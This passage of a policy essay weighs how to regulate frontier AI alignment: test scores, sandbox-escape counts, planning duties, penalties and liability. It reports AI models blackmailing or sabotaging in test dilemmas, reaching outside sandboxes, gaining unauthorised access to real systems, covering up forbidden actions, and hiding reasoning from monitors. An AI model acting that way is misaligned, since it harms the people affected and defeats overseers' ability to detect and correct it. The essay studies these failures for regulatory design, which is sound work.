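A score can also lose its meaning because the developer has trained the model on cases similar to those in the test. Anthropic researchers did this deliberately in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved in 22% of cases. They then generated many scenarios with a similar structure and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which it resisted the temptation. The rate fell to 15%, or to about 3% when the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting. With nearly three times as much data that included this ethical reasoning, it fell to about 1%.

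Training on test-like cases brought no such improvement on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general. Anthropic had no legal reason to train for a higher score, but a performance standard based on a known test would give every developer a legal reason to do so.

The same work also contains some of the best evidence that alignment from training can be real and general. The researchers trained a model on a different set of conversations, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. These conversations looked much less like the test, yet about a twenty-eighth as much data produced the same improvement. The resulting model also did better on a broader alignment audit. OpenAI similarly reports that models it trained to show beneficial traits behaved better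 in situations unlike the training cases, and were harder to push towards harmful behaviour with hostile prompts or further training.

A good score can therefore mean that a model has improved broadly. But in Anthropic's experiment, two models with about the same score differed on the wider audit, and a regulator who saw only the score could not have told them apart. To use such a score, the government would need to know how the developer had trained the model, or keep a set of test scenarios that the developer had never seen.

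### What a count can stand for

Some kinds of misbehaviour are fairly easy to count. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gives its models routine tasks inside deliberately weakened sandboxes and puts something outside that would help them finish. Evaluators can see whether an agent goes and gets it without having to guess at the agent's aims. Recent Claude models went and got it in a fifth to a third of cases.

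This is the strongest kind of evidence for measurability, because a tester can estimate the rate of such common behaviour from relatively few scenarios. If a model reached outside in 30 of 100 scenarios, the 95% range for its true rate would be roughly 21% to 40%, and a regulator could run many times that number of scenarios. Detecting small differences between models takes far more. A tester would need over 100,000 scenarios per model to have a good chance of telling a true rate of 3% from one of 3.2%.

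The test's definition of what it counts also matters. O'Rahilly and Kaviani distinguish reaching outside the sandbox from what a model does once it is there, and they report that recent Claude models go on to misbehave far less often than earlier ones did. The headline of Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, could refer to either count. If a statute limited "escapes" without defining them, a developer could count only misbehaviour while a critic counted every time the model reached outside.

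The measured rate also depends on how the model is deployed. O'Rahilly and Kaviani reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96% with simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model. A regulator would therefore have to test the model in the set-up that customers use.

Within these limits, the count is a good measure of how one version of a model handles tempting access in scenarios like these. It can expose a bad model and show whether a fix worked. It is a much weaker guide to whether the model would deceive its developer or resist correction, because the evidence is mixed on how far good behaviour in one setting carries over to another. Nothing links a sandbox score to alignment in general the way chemistry links a plant's carbon dioxide emissions to its inputs, and a developer can weaken whatever relation exists by training on the sandbox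 test.

### Which parts are costly to measure

Misbehaviour is cheap to measure if it happens fairly often, leaves a clear trace and does not depend on whether the model infers that it is being monitored. Two likely examples are an agent using credentials it was told to leave alone and an agent violating an explicit prohibition in ordinary work. A government could estimate how often each happens at modest cost if it kept its test scenarios secret and replaced them regularly.

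Rare failures cost much more to measure than common ones because they take more trials to detect. Deception and sabotage are also costly to measure, because a model succeeds at them by leaving nothing for a tester to find. These are also the failures that worry lawmakers most. A regulator would hope never to observe a loss-of-control catastrophe.

Measuring alignment can be expensive and still be possible. Højmark and colleagues measured something that ordinary test scores could not show, but they needed permission to retrain the model, and they made 36 retrained copies of each version just to study harmless coding preferences. The European Commission can now obtain the access to do similar work, but it would have to repeat the exercise for every new model and could not yet rely on an agreed method. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds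 a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field. On the evidence of late 2026, alignment as a whole is expensive for a government to assess, though some parts of it are cheap.

That answer would change if developers could show that test results predict behaviour in use. A company could publish an expected failure rate before each release, then compare it with the rate people find by closely checking a random sample of real runs. It would also help if researchers changed a model's belief about whether it was being tested and found that its behaviour stayed the same. If the rates matched and behaviour stayed the same over several generations of models, including models trained on similar tests, a measured failure rate would be a good proxy for the more common kinds of misalignment. A performance standard would then be the better instrument for those kinds, and the case for a planning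 duty would rest on failures too rare to count.

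## Step two: judge whether developers differ and what they know

The other scale on Coglianese and Lazer's grid measures how much regulated firms differ from one another and change over time. A planning duty is the better choice only if developers vary or change too much for the law to prescribe one good alignment technique and can work out more cheaply than a government how to align their models.

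### The argument from variety

Coglianese and Crum argue that uniform rules need a fairly stable class of firms or products that cause known problems for reasons people understand. They describe AI as a suite of technologies rather than a single one. Even two neural networks can differ in how their designers arrange the units, what data they learn from, how engineers prepare that data, and what the loss function (the formula that training tries to minimise) rewards. Changing any of these can greatly affect what the finished system does.

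The harms vary just as much. In 2018 a self-driving test car in Arizona killed a woman crossing a street at night. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never settled on whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that had learned to favour men from past applications, most of which came from men. A London coroner found that social media, where algorithms had recommended material about self-harm, contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide. No single design rule would have prevented all three. A fixed rule can fail even on one problem. If a regulator bans race as an input, a model can still discriminate by race by using postcodes.

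A duty on frontier developers would leave out most of these products. The remaining variety is in what people do with a single general-purpose model. Coglianese and Crum rightly point out that this variety makes performance tests harder to apply to such models. But the grid's other scale already covers how hard outcomes are to measure, so counting this variety as a difference between firms would count the same difficulty twice. A technology standard mainly needs firms' operations to be alike, so a regulator can require the same guard on every bakery's dough mixer even if the bakeries make different kinds of bread.

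### A dozen developers and 25,000 chemical sites

About a dozen AI companies have published safety frameworks. By contrast, when Coglianese and Lazer wrote in 2003, the US process safety rule for hazardous chemicals covered more than 25,000 facilities, including pharmaceutical plants and public wastewater works. They took the large number alone as a sign that the firms differed greatly. Even in the narrow fruit juice industry, the Food and Drug Administration had found that no two processors had the same source of materials, the same technique or identical facilities.

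Nobody can draw that inference from a dozen companies, and the evidence suggests that frontier developers are fairly similar. They generally train a large neural network on a huge amount of text, then shape its behaviour with further training, including reinforcement learning. They also run into the same problems at about the same time. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI has found the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

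The companies' research priorities have also moved in similar directions. Over the past year, Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside models, has put less effort into fully understanding their mechanisms and more into work that could improve safety now or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's equivalent team had already made a similar change by December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Lewis Smith and seven colleagues, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

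Two research teams are a small sample, and companies keep much of their training secret. Developers also differ in how they release models. Some let anyone download their models' weights and cannot monitor or correct the copies afterwards, so they could not comply with a rule that required a monitor on every copy in use. Methods may also vary within a company. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its models, covers those on general release and notes that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

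Differences between firms matter less, though, when there are only a few firms. Suppose a regulator has 100 technical staff. If they oversaw 25,000 chemical sites, each would be responsible for 250. If they oversaw 12 developers, there would be about eight staff for each. The regulator could then study every developer closely and write a separate technical rule for each, or approve each plan in advance. The comparison is a little unfair, since one chemical company can own many sites and one developer can train many versions of a model in a year. Even so, the differences between frontier developers are a weak reason to prefer a planning duty.

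### Rapid change and technology standards

The speed of change is a stronger reason to count the industry as varied on the grid, and it applies however alike the firms are. In May 2026 alone, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* listed two new studies of how well alignment training carries over to new situations and a collection of test cases that exploit blind spots in AI monitors.

But the harm that change does to a technology standard depends on how long the required technique lasts compared with how long the rule takes to write, and some techniques can last a long time even in a fast-moving industry. If lawmakers need two years to write a rule, and the technique they choose stays the best available for only 18 months, the rule is out of date before it takes effect. If the technique lasts ten years, the rule is current for eight.

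Monitoring a model's written reasoning will probably become outdated quickly. In 2025 a legislature could reasonably have required every developer to do it. Now that models write down less of their reasoning, Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to develop "white-box" monitoring, which inspects a model's internal activity. Such a rule would require a developer to maintain the weakening method and give it no credit for building a replacement. Coglianese and Lazer describe a similar risk in pollution regulation, where firms that must buy a particular control technology may come to rely on it and neglect process changes that would reduce their use of toxic chemicals.

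Some other safeguards should last longer. A developer can cut a test environment off from the internet, log what an agent does, and restrict who can copy a model's weights. These measures don't depend much on how the developer trained the model. Coglianese and Lazer allow for this when they suggest applying their analysis separately to different parts of a problem. An ageing rule can also remain useful as a minimum if it takes little effort to comply with and developers are free to do more.

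So rapid change alone does not rule out technology standards. It is a good argument against fixing a particular training or monitoring method in a statute for years, but a much weaker one against rules about a model's surroundings. Even a requirement to use a particular training method could in principle stay current if the legislature let an agency update the rule every year. The agency would then face the harder problem of knowing which method works.

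### Validated limits in food and in alignment

Food processors can solve this problem because heat kills bacteria at a predictable rate. In the standard simple model, the number of survivors at a given temperature falls tenfold every D minutes, and microbiologists can measure D in a laboratory. If a product starts with N₀ bacteria, the number left after t minutes is

N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

A plant that wants to cut salmonella ten-million-fold must therefore hold the food at that temperature for seven times D, or three and a half minutes if D is half a minute. D depends on the food as well as the temperature, but for a given product it is much the same in any oven, and workers can check the temperature with a thermometer. Under the Food and Drug Administration's guidance on fish, which Coglianese and Lazer quote, processors may use critical limits other than the suggested ones but are responsible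 for establishing scientifically that those limits are adequate, which they can do because the science exists.

The equivalent for alignment would be a finding that training a model on a certain number of examples of a certain type makes it deceive its overseers at least ten times less often, even in situations unlike the examples. The finding would also have to hold for the next model. No alignment method appears to have a limit like this. In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, the amount of data that produced the same improvement varied nearly thirtyfold depending on the kind of data.

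Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement in a statement of research priorities, not an experimental result, and Lindsey, who leads interpretability work, has some reason to stress problems that interpretability could help with. But Anthropic has a commercial reason to make its training sound reliable, so the admission deserves some weight. The company's constitution includes a milder statement that training models is difficult and that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

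There is good evidence on the other side. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to fix ten alignment failures, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and giving in to prompts designed to get around safeguards. Working on one failure at a time, an agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model with it for about half an hour on a single chip, and used the scores on safety benchmarks to improve the method. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to audits with longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

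This is probably the closest thing to a validated control in alignment, because the researchers checked whether each fix worked outside the conditions that produced it. It still falls short of a control such as a cooking temperature, because the methods made failures less common without establishing a maximum rate. A model that can be retrained in half an hour on one chip is also probably far smaller than a frontier model, so a frontier developer would have to assume that the results hold at much larger sizes. Chen and colleagues also deliberately chose failures that public benchmarks can already measure, leaving out problems where human judges might miss a mistake.

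Any limit might also become outdated. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. A plant that established its cooking time in 1996 can still rely on it for the same product, because heat still kills salmonella in the same way. But a developer that established how much training its 2025 model needed would have to do the work again for its 2026 model, without knowing in advance whether the method still worked.

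### Knowing more than the regulator and knowing enough

Coglianese and Lazer's assumption about what firms know is comparative. It can be true even if firms know very little, as long as the government would have to spend more than they would to learn the same thing.

The relevant knowledge is mostly everyday knowledge of a particular site. Managers know the weaknesses of their staff and equipment, how a step in the process could go wrong, and how a new machine would change the speed of the line. Frontier developers have a lot of this kind of knowledge. They know what data they used, what their graders rewarded, and what their models did in millions of runs, all of which a government would have to ask them for.

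But a developer can know everything about how it trained a model and still not know what the model learned. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a model for reading chest X-rays that might classify scans by the timestamps in their corners instead of by the patient's chest. Its developer could know which scans it used and how accurate the model was, and still miss the problem. Frontier developers face this difficulty with much more complicated behaviour. Anthropic, for example, presents its "persona selection model" as a theory that might help explain why modern training tends to produce human-like AIs. That caution is reasonable for research in progress, but developers understand what training produces much less well than food scientists understand heat.

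Developers can identify a hazard in advance and still fail to prevent it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses the incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both problems in the system cards it publishes with its models, and almost certainly knew about them in more detail than any regulator did, but had not eliminated them.

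However, knowing about the tendencies was enough to justify other precautions that engineers know how to take, such as checking a test environment's internet connection before every run. A developer can therefore know enough to contain a model without knowing enough to align it. For now, the strongest parts of a developer's plan will probably be about containment, even if the statute calls the requirement an alignment duty.

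Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management for frontier AI, and sorted the unsolved problems by whether scientists lack a consensus, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or companies fail to do what experts agree on. A planning duty is best suited to the last kind of problem, because the regulator can tell companies to do the work and can recognise when they have done it. Where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, the regulator first has to decide which to follow. Where there is no scientific consensus, a company can write a long and honest plan without knowing whether it will work.

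Many real problems combine ignorance with lack of effort. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and the methods for anticipating misuse are immature, especially for frontier systems, whose abilities depend on the prompt and on which tools a user connects. A law requiring such lists would lead developers to produce more of them, but regulators would have trouble telling which ones were complete. Coglianese and Lazer foresaw this difficulty, writing that the conditions that stop a government from setting a technology or performance standard may also stop it from recognising good management.

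The comparative assumption is also open to some doubt. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the AI agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help. If an AI agent can find good training methods using public literature and public benchmarks, a government with enough computing power could run the same search. It would still need access to the developer's model to apply the results, and the European Commission can now obtain such access. For failures that are easy to measure, developers may lose much of their advantage in working out fixes, while keeping their advantage in knowing their own operations.

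### Making developers learn

Defenders of a planning duty can reply that developers do not need the answers at the start, because the duty will make them look for answers. Coglianese and Lazer make this argument about firms in general. A company may overlook a risk because studying it costs more than the company expects to gain or, on another theory of how firms behave, because its managers settle for "good enough" and focus on other things. A law that requires the analysis can overcome both problems. Coglianese and Crum think a planning duty can force AI firms to define harms that are currently vague and to search for a broad range of harms. They add that it may be the only practical option where harms are ill-defined or hidden.

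A made-up example shows when the reply works. Suppose a study of a model's failures would cost $10 million and has a one-in-five chance of finding a fix. The fix would be worth $30 million to the developer and another $200 million to everyone else. The developer's expected gain is $6 million, so it will not pay for the study. The expected gain to everyone, including the developer, is $46 million, so the law should make it pay. If the chance of success were only one in 100, the total expected gain would fall to $2.3 million, and the law would force the developer to waste most of the $10 million.

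The Arizona crash resembles the first version. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a regulator or outside auditor reviewing the company's plan might have called for more testing at night, which could have prevented the death. Testing at night required no new methods. Alignment offers similar opportunities. For example, researchers already know how to check whether training improved a model's behaviour in situations unlike the training examples. A planning duty could make every developer run such checks.

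Finding out whether a capable model is hiding its aims is closer to the second version, since nobody has a reliable method. The law can require a developer to fund research and record what it tried, but it cannot require a discovery. Any one study may be unlikely to succeed, but a discovery could be valuable enough to justify funding the search. Much of that value would go to other developers and the public, so each company has too little reason to search alone. Governments could also fund this research directly. Ziosi and colleagues assign open problems to regulators, standards bodies, academic researchers and outside evaluators as well as to developers, so a planning duty would reach only some of those who need to do the work.

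The duty would also add more at some companies than at others. Anthropic already publishes a lot of alignment research without being legally required to. A rival that trains similar models but studies them less would have more to learn from a compulsory analysis. This difference in effort may be the most important one between frontier developers, and it is a better argument for a planning duty than any difference in their technology.

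### When the developer is the problem

All of this assumes that the developer wants an aligned model. Coglianese and Crum compare their three cases of conflict between firm, regulator and tool to a dog whose owner trained it to bite, a dog whose owner trained it badly, and a dog that refuses to obey. They use the comparison to help a regulator decide what management a firm needs, but it also shows the limits of a planning duty.

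A planning duty helps most with a badly trained system, because the fault lies in the developer's own process and a careful search has a fair chance of finding it.

If a system defies both the developer and the regulator, the developer still has a reason to fix the problem but may not know how, and the system may interfere with the evidence. Lindsey mentions attempts by AI systems to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. A plan that relied on what such a system wrote about itself could miss the behaviour it was meant to catch.

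It can be hard to tell defiance from bad training. In the UK government's cybersecurity exercise, Mythos 5 was pursuing a task its testers had set, which suggests bad training, but it took a series of unauthorised actions. A developer would be wise to plan for both.

A planning duty is least effective against a developer with bad goals. Suppose a company trains its assistant to keep lonely users talking for as long as possible, because longer conversations bring in more money. The company knows exactly what it is doing and how well it works. Coglianese and Lazer's assumption about knowledge holds more clearly here than anywhere else in alignment, but the company doesn't want to use its knowledge for the public's benefit. They warn that the hazards a firm's expertise would help it find may be the same ones it has the opportunity and incentive to hide. The company could write a thorough plan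 about cyberattacks and biological weapons and leave out its own business model.

Coglianese and Crum would regulate AI with a bad record more strictly, with more frequent monitoring, more disclosure of test results and perhaps approval of the company's management plan. That could help once the harm is known. But a direct prohibition would probably work better for a harmful goal that a legislature can name. A regulator can forbid a company from training a model for a particular purpose without understanding how the model works, and much of the evidence of a violation would be in the company's training objectives and internal messages.

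## Step three: decide whether to require the plan, its execution or both

Even a developer that wants an aligned model may not want to pay to check whether its model is aligned, or to fix it if it isn't. A drafter therefore has to decide whether to require developers to write a plan, carry it out, or both. Coglianese and Lazer call this the most significant choice in designing management-based regulation. The Massachusetts toxics law requires only the plan. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that California and New York require both the plan and its execution.

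### The two-stage model

Coglianese and Lazer imagine a firm that makes two decisions. It first decides whether to plan, which includes studying the risk and possible remedies. If it plans, it then decides whether to carry the plan out. Four quantities determine what it does:

- P1 is the expected penalty for not planning.
- P2 is the expected penalty for planning but not carrying out the plan.
- Cp is the cost of planning.
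- M is the firm's payoff from carrying out the plan. It is negative if the remedy costs the firm more than it brings in, and the firm learns its value only by planning.

An expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A $10 million fine that the firm has a one-in-ten chance of paying is an expected penalty of $1 million. The firm can end up in three positions:

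| What the firm does | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Does not plan | −P1 |
| Plans and carries out the plan | M − Cp |
| Plans but does not carry out the plan | −P2 − Cp |

By the second decision, the firm has already spent Cp, so it carries out the plan if M is greater than −P2. It will accept a loss of up to P2 to avoid the penalty.

When the firm decides whether to plan, it doesn't yet know M, but it knows it will later choose the better of M and −P2. Planning is therefore worth E[max(M, −P2)] − Cp, where E is the probability-weighted average over everything the firm might find. The firm plans if this exceeds −P1. This agrees with Coglianese and Lazer's decision tree, in which the firm considers all four quantities at the first stage and only P2 and M at the second.

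They use E(M) for the payoff the firm expects at the first stage. Plans that would lose money count as zero, because without penalties the firm would drop them. In their example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million and a 90% chance that it will reveal nothing profitable. E(M) is then $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that.

### Four scenarios

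Coglianese and Lazer distinguish four scenarios by asking whether planning and carrying out the plan would each pay without any penalties.

| Scenario | Does planning pay? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the law must require | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes: E(M) > Cp | Yes: M > 0 | Nothing | The EU's voluntary environmental management scheme |
| B | No: E(M) < Cp | Yes: M > 0 | Planning | The Massachusetts toxics law |
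| C | Yes: E(M) > Cp | No: M < 0 | Carrying out the plan | A firm looking for savings finds a way to cut pollution that would cost it money |
| D | No: E(M) < Cp | No: M < 0 | Both | HACCP in meat plants |

In Scenario A, the government can simply publish guidelines, though some firms may adopt them only for the publicity.

In Scenario B, the firm would act on what it learned from planning but won't pay to plan. The government can penalise it for not planning or subsidise the planning, for example by providing training. Enforcement is fairly easy because the regulator may only need to check the firm's effort. For a frontier developer, that could mean checking whether it hired qualified testers and how much time and computing power they had.

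In Scenario C, the firm does the research anyway, and the regulator has to make it act on the results. To do this, the regulator needs access to the firm's data, the expertise to judge whether the plan follows from the data, and a way to check that the firm carries out the plan.

Scenario D is the hardest to regulate, and Coglianese and Lazer think it is probably the most common. If the regulator can't judge the planning, firms will write plans that are cheap for them instead of good for the public, and if it can judge only the planning, they will write good plans but not carry them out if they are expensive. Meat plants are in this position because contaminated food is hard to trace back to a particular plant, which weakens their commercial reasons to prevent contamination.

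A legislature has to choose its mandate before anyone knows M. The same developer could end up in Scenario A if it finds a cheap improvement in its research, or in Scenario C if it finds an expensive flaw.

### How enforcement can stop a firm from looking

A duty only to carry out plans, which Scenario C seems to call for, also affects the firm's first decision, whether to look for improvements. Coglianese and Lazer show this by extending their example. The firm still has a 10% chance of finding a way to save $1 million, but it now also has a 10% chance of finding something that would benefit only the public, which the regulator would force it to carry out at a cost of $2 million. Its expected payoff falls from $100,000 to −$100,000, even before the cost of planning. The firm therefore chooses not to look, and the public loses the chance of both the profitable improvement and the expensive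 one.

A smaller penalty doesn't solve the problem. If P2 were $500,000, the firm would rather pay it than spend $2 million. Planning would be worth $50,000 before its cost, so the firm might still plan, but it would carry out only the profitable plan. No value of P2 by itself can get the firm to carry out the expensive one.

A firm that has found an expensive remedy has a reason to hide it. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a duty to carry out plans must come with enough planning requirements for the regulator to see what the firm found. So in practice the choice is between requiring only the plan and requiring both the plan and its execution.

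### An invented alignment audit

Suppose a developer is considering a deep audit of a new AI model for hidden misalignment. Using invented numbers, the audit costs $5 million. It has an 80% chance of a clean result, which is worth $10 million in sales to cautious customers, and a 20% chance of finding a serious flaw, which would delay the release for repairs at a cost of $200 million.

With no penalties, the developer would ignore a flaw if it found one. The audit is worth 0.8 × $10 million − $5 million, or $3 million, so the developer runs it. A planning duty would add nothing because the developer already looks for flaws, but the public needs it to repair any it finds.

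Now suppose the law also penalises the developer for leaving a known flaw in place:

| Expected penalty for not repairing (P2) | What the developer would do about a flaw | Value of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Ignore it | +$3 million |
| $1 million | Ignore it | +$2.8 million |
| $15 million | Ignore it | $0 |
| $100 million | Ignore it | −$17 million |
| Over $200 million, or certain enforcement | Repair it | −$37 million |

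California can impose at most $1 million for one violation, and an expected penalty of that size has almost no effect. Above $15 million, the developer stops auditing unless it also faces a penalty for that. It would repair a known flaw only if the expected penalty exceeded $200 million. A legislature that kept raising only the penalty for ignoring known flaws would therefore cause the developer to stop looking for flaws long before the penalty was high enough to make it repair them.

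The solution is to penalise the failure to audit as well. If the developer is certain that the regulator will enforce the repair, it will audit only if the expected penalty for skipping the audit, P1, is more than $37 million. If the regulator has a 50% chance of catching a developer that skips the audit, the fine has to be more than $74 million.

P1 must also apply to a bad audit. Suppose a shallow audit costs $1 million, never finds the flaw, and produces a certificate worth $4 million in sales. If this audit satisfies the law, the developer gains $3 million instead of losing $37 million. Even a very large penalty for having no audit would then only make the developer buy the shallow one.

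### What liability changes

The developer might also have to compensate anyone the flaw harmed. Suppose an unrepaired flaw has a 5% chance of causing $5 billion of damage. The expected harm is $250 million, so the repair is worth its $200 million cost. How this liability affects the developer depends on whether it would also be liable for a flaw it had never found.

If the developer were liable only for flaws it knew about, finding a flaw and ignoring it would cost $250 million in expected damages. The developer would rather repair the flaw than ignore it, but it would still prefer not to look, because auditing would leave it $37 million worse off than not auditing. This kind of liability therefore has the same effect as enforcing the repair with certainty, and P1 must again exceed $37 million.

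If the developer were liable whether or not it knew about the flaw, skipping the audit would cost it an average of $50 million (20% of $250 million). Auditing and making any necessary repair would cost an average of $37 million. The developer would therefore do both even without a regulatory penalty.

Liability for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, falls in between. A court might decide that a careful developer would have run the audit, but the victims would have to prove it. If the expected liability for an undiscovered flaw were $100 million, skipping the audit would cost the developer $20 million, and P1 would still have to exceed $17 million. Without a penalty, the developer would audit only if that expected liability exceeded $185 million. A statutory duty to audit would probably help the victims, because they could cite it as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

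Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours a version of this in-between rule. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he proposes that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI legislation. He also says that liability alone is not enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, agrees with all of this. Coglianese and Lazer also treat liability as sometimes inadequate by itself, especially for problems such as pollution.

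### Commercial reasons to want aligned models

The choice depends on how far a firm's interests overlap with the public's. A food company known for making people ill will not stay in business long. A company whose AI agents delete customers' files will lose customers, so it has good reason to find and fix that fault.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes another incentive. When new employees join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei reports that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

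This is a chief executive's account of his own company, and Mowshowitz disputes parts of it. Job candidates may praise a practice to fit in, which could mislead rivals about how much it matters. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

Even if Amodei is right, these incentives depend on what customers and recruits can see, so they are much weaker for the flaws that worry lawmakers most, such as those that appear once in many millions of runs or only when a company uses an AI model internally.

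But Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can also spur a race to the bottom. Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time and asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

### Anthropic drops its unilateral commitment to pause

Anthropic's handling of its own plan is the best evidence of competitive pressure. The company first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that in early versions the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

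Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. A week earlier, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Amodei had admitted the company struggled to balance safety with profits. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The company attributes the change to a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

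Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its announcement. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a company acting alone would find it very hard to put the safeguards for the highest levels in place. Anthropic cited a report that found the strongest standard for protecting model weights was "currently not possible" to meet.

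The announcement also contains evidence that the old commitments worked for a while. They led Anthropic to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons misuse, and the company introduced that level of safeguards in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost. It expected later levels might cost far more, and it rewrote the policy before reaching them.

This looks a lot like Scenario C. The company planned voluntarily, discovered that carrying out the plan could be much more expensive than expected, and changed the plan. The old policy was never a reliable P2, because the company could revise it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, says the policy had always warned that Anthropic might remove key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

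However, if a pause by one careful company would make the world less safe, as Anthropic argues, forcing only that company to carry out its plan would harm the public as well as the company. That is a reason to impose the duty on every developer at once rather than leave plans voluntary.

Anthropic kept some commitments to delay. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match their safety. Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, when the pressure to skip a repair would be greatest. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate. Mowshowitz,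 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the new approach as giving up hard commitments and relying on arguments the company itself finds reasonable.

California's law would probably not have prevented the change. It lets developers revise their frameworks as long as they publish the changes and the reasons. Anthropic also covers its legal duties in separate documents, so the state-law duty to carry out the plan may not apply to every promise in the voluntary policy. A drafter who wanted the duty to hold after a developer finds a serious flaw could require the developer to keep following the version of the plan in force at that time.

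Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that in late November the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. So competition doesn't always prevent a company from slowing down. But the same announcement suggests that a company will do much less alone than it would accept as a rule for everyone. Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers could use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, while Anthropic will try 14 days on its own.

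### The scenario to draft for

Which scenario a frontier developer is in depends on the company and the problem. For misbehaviour that customers notice, developers are mostly in Scenario A, or in Scenario B if the cause is expensive to find. A company that already studies its models closely is in Scenario C when it finds a flaw that would be expensive to repair. For rare or hidden flaws, a company that does little alignment research is in Scenario D, because it has too little reason to look for them or act on them.

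A statute has to cover all of these companies, and the dangerous cases are in Scenarios C and D, so it should require developers both to write the plan and to carry it out. Requiring only the plan would be enough if alignment problems usually had profitable solutions, as Massachusetts officials hoped would be true of toxic chemicals. That may be true of ordinary reliability problems, but it is a poor assumption about a flaw that could delay a company's main product during a race.

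Coglianese and Lazer suggest that their scenarios can also guide enforcement once a law requires both the plan and its execution. A regulator could spend most of its effort at a company like Anthropic checking what happened after an audit found a problem, and most of its effort at a company less inclined to investigate checking whether anyone had looked for problems.

### What the two-stage model leaves out

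In the model, M depends only on the firm itself, but the cost of a delay also depends on what rivals do. In the invented example, most of the $200 million cost might come from customers switching to another developer. If the cost were only $40 million when every developer had to wait at the same time, an expected penalty of just over $40 million would make repair worthwhile, and P1 would need to exceed only $5 million instead of $37 million.

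This works only if each developer believes that the others will wait. If P2 is $50 million, a developer that expects its rivals to carry on would still lose $200 million by repairing the flaw, so it would pay the penalty instead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. In an essay discussed by Lawfare, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A national law can give developers that assurance only about the companies it covers.

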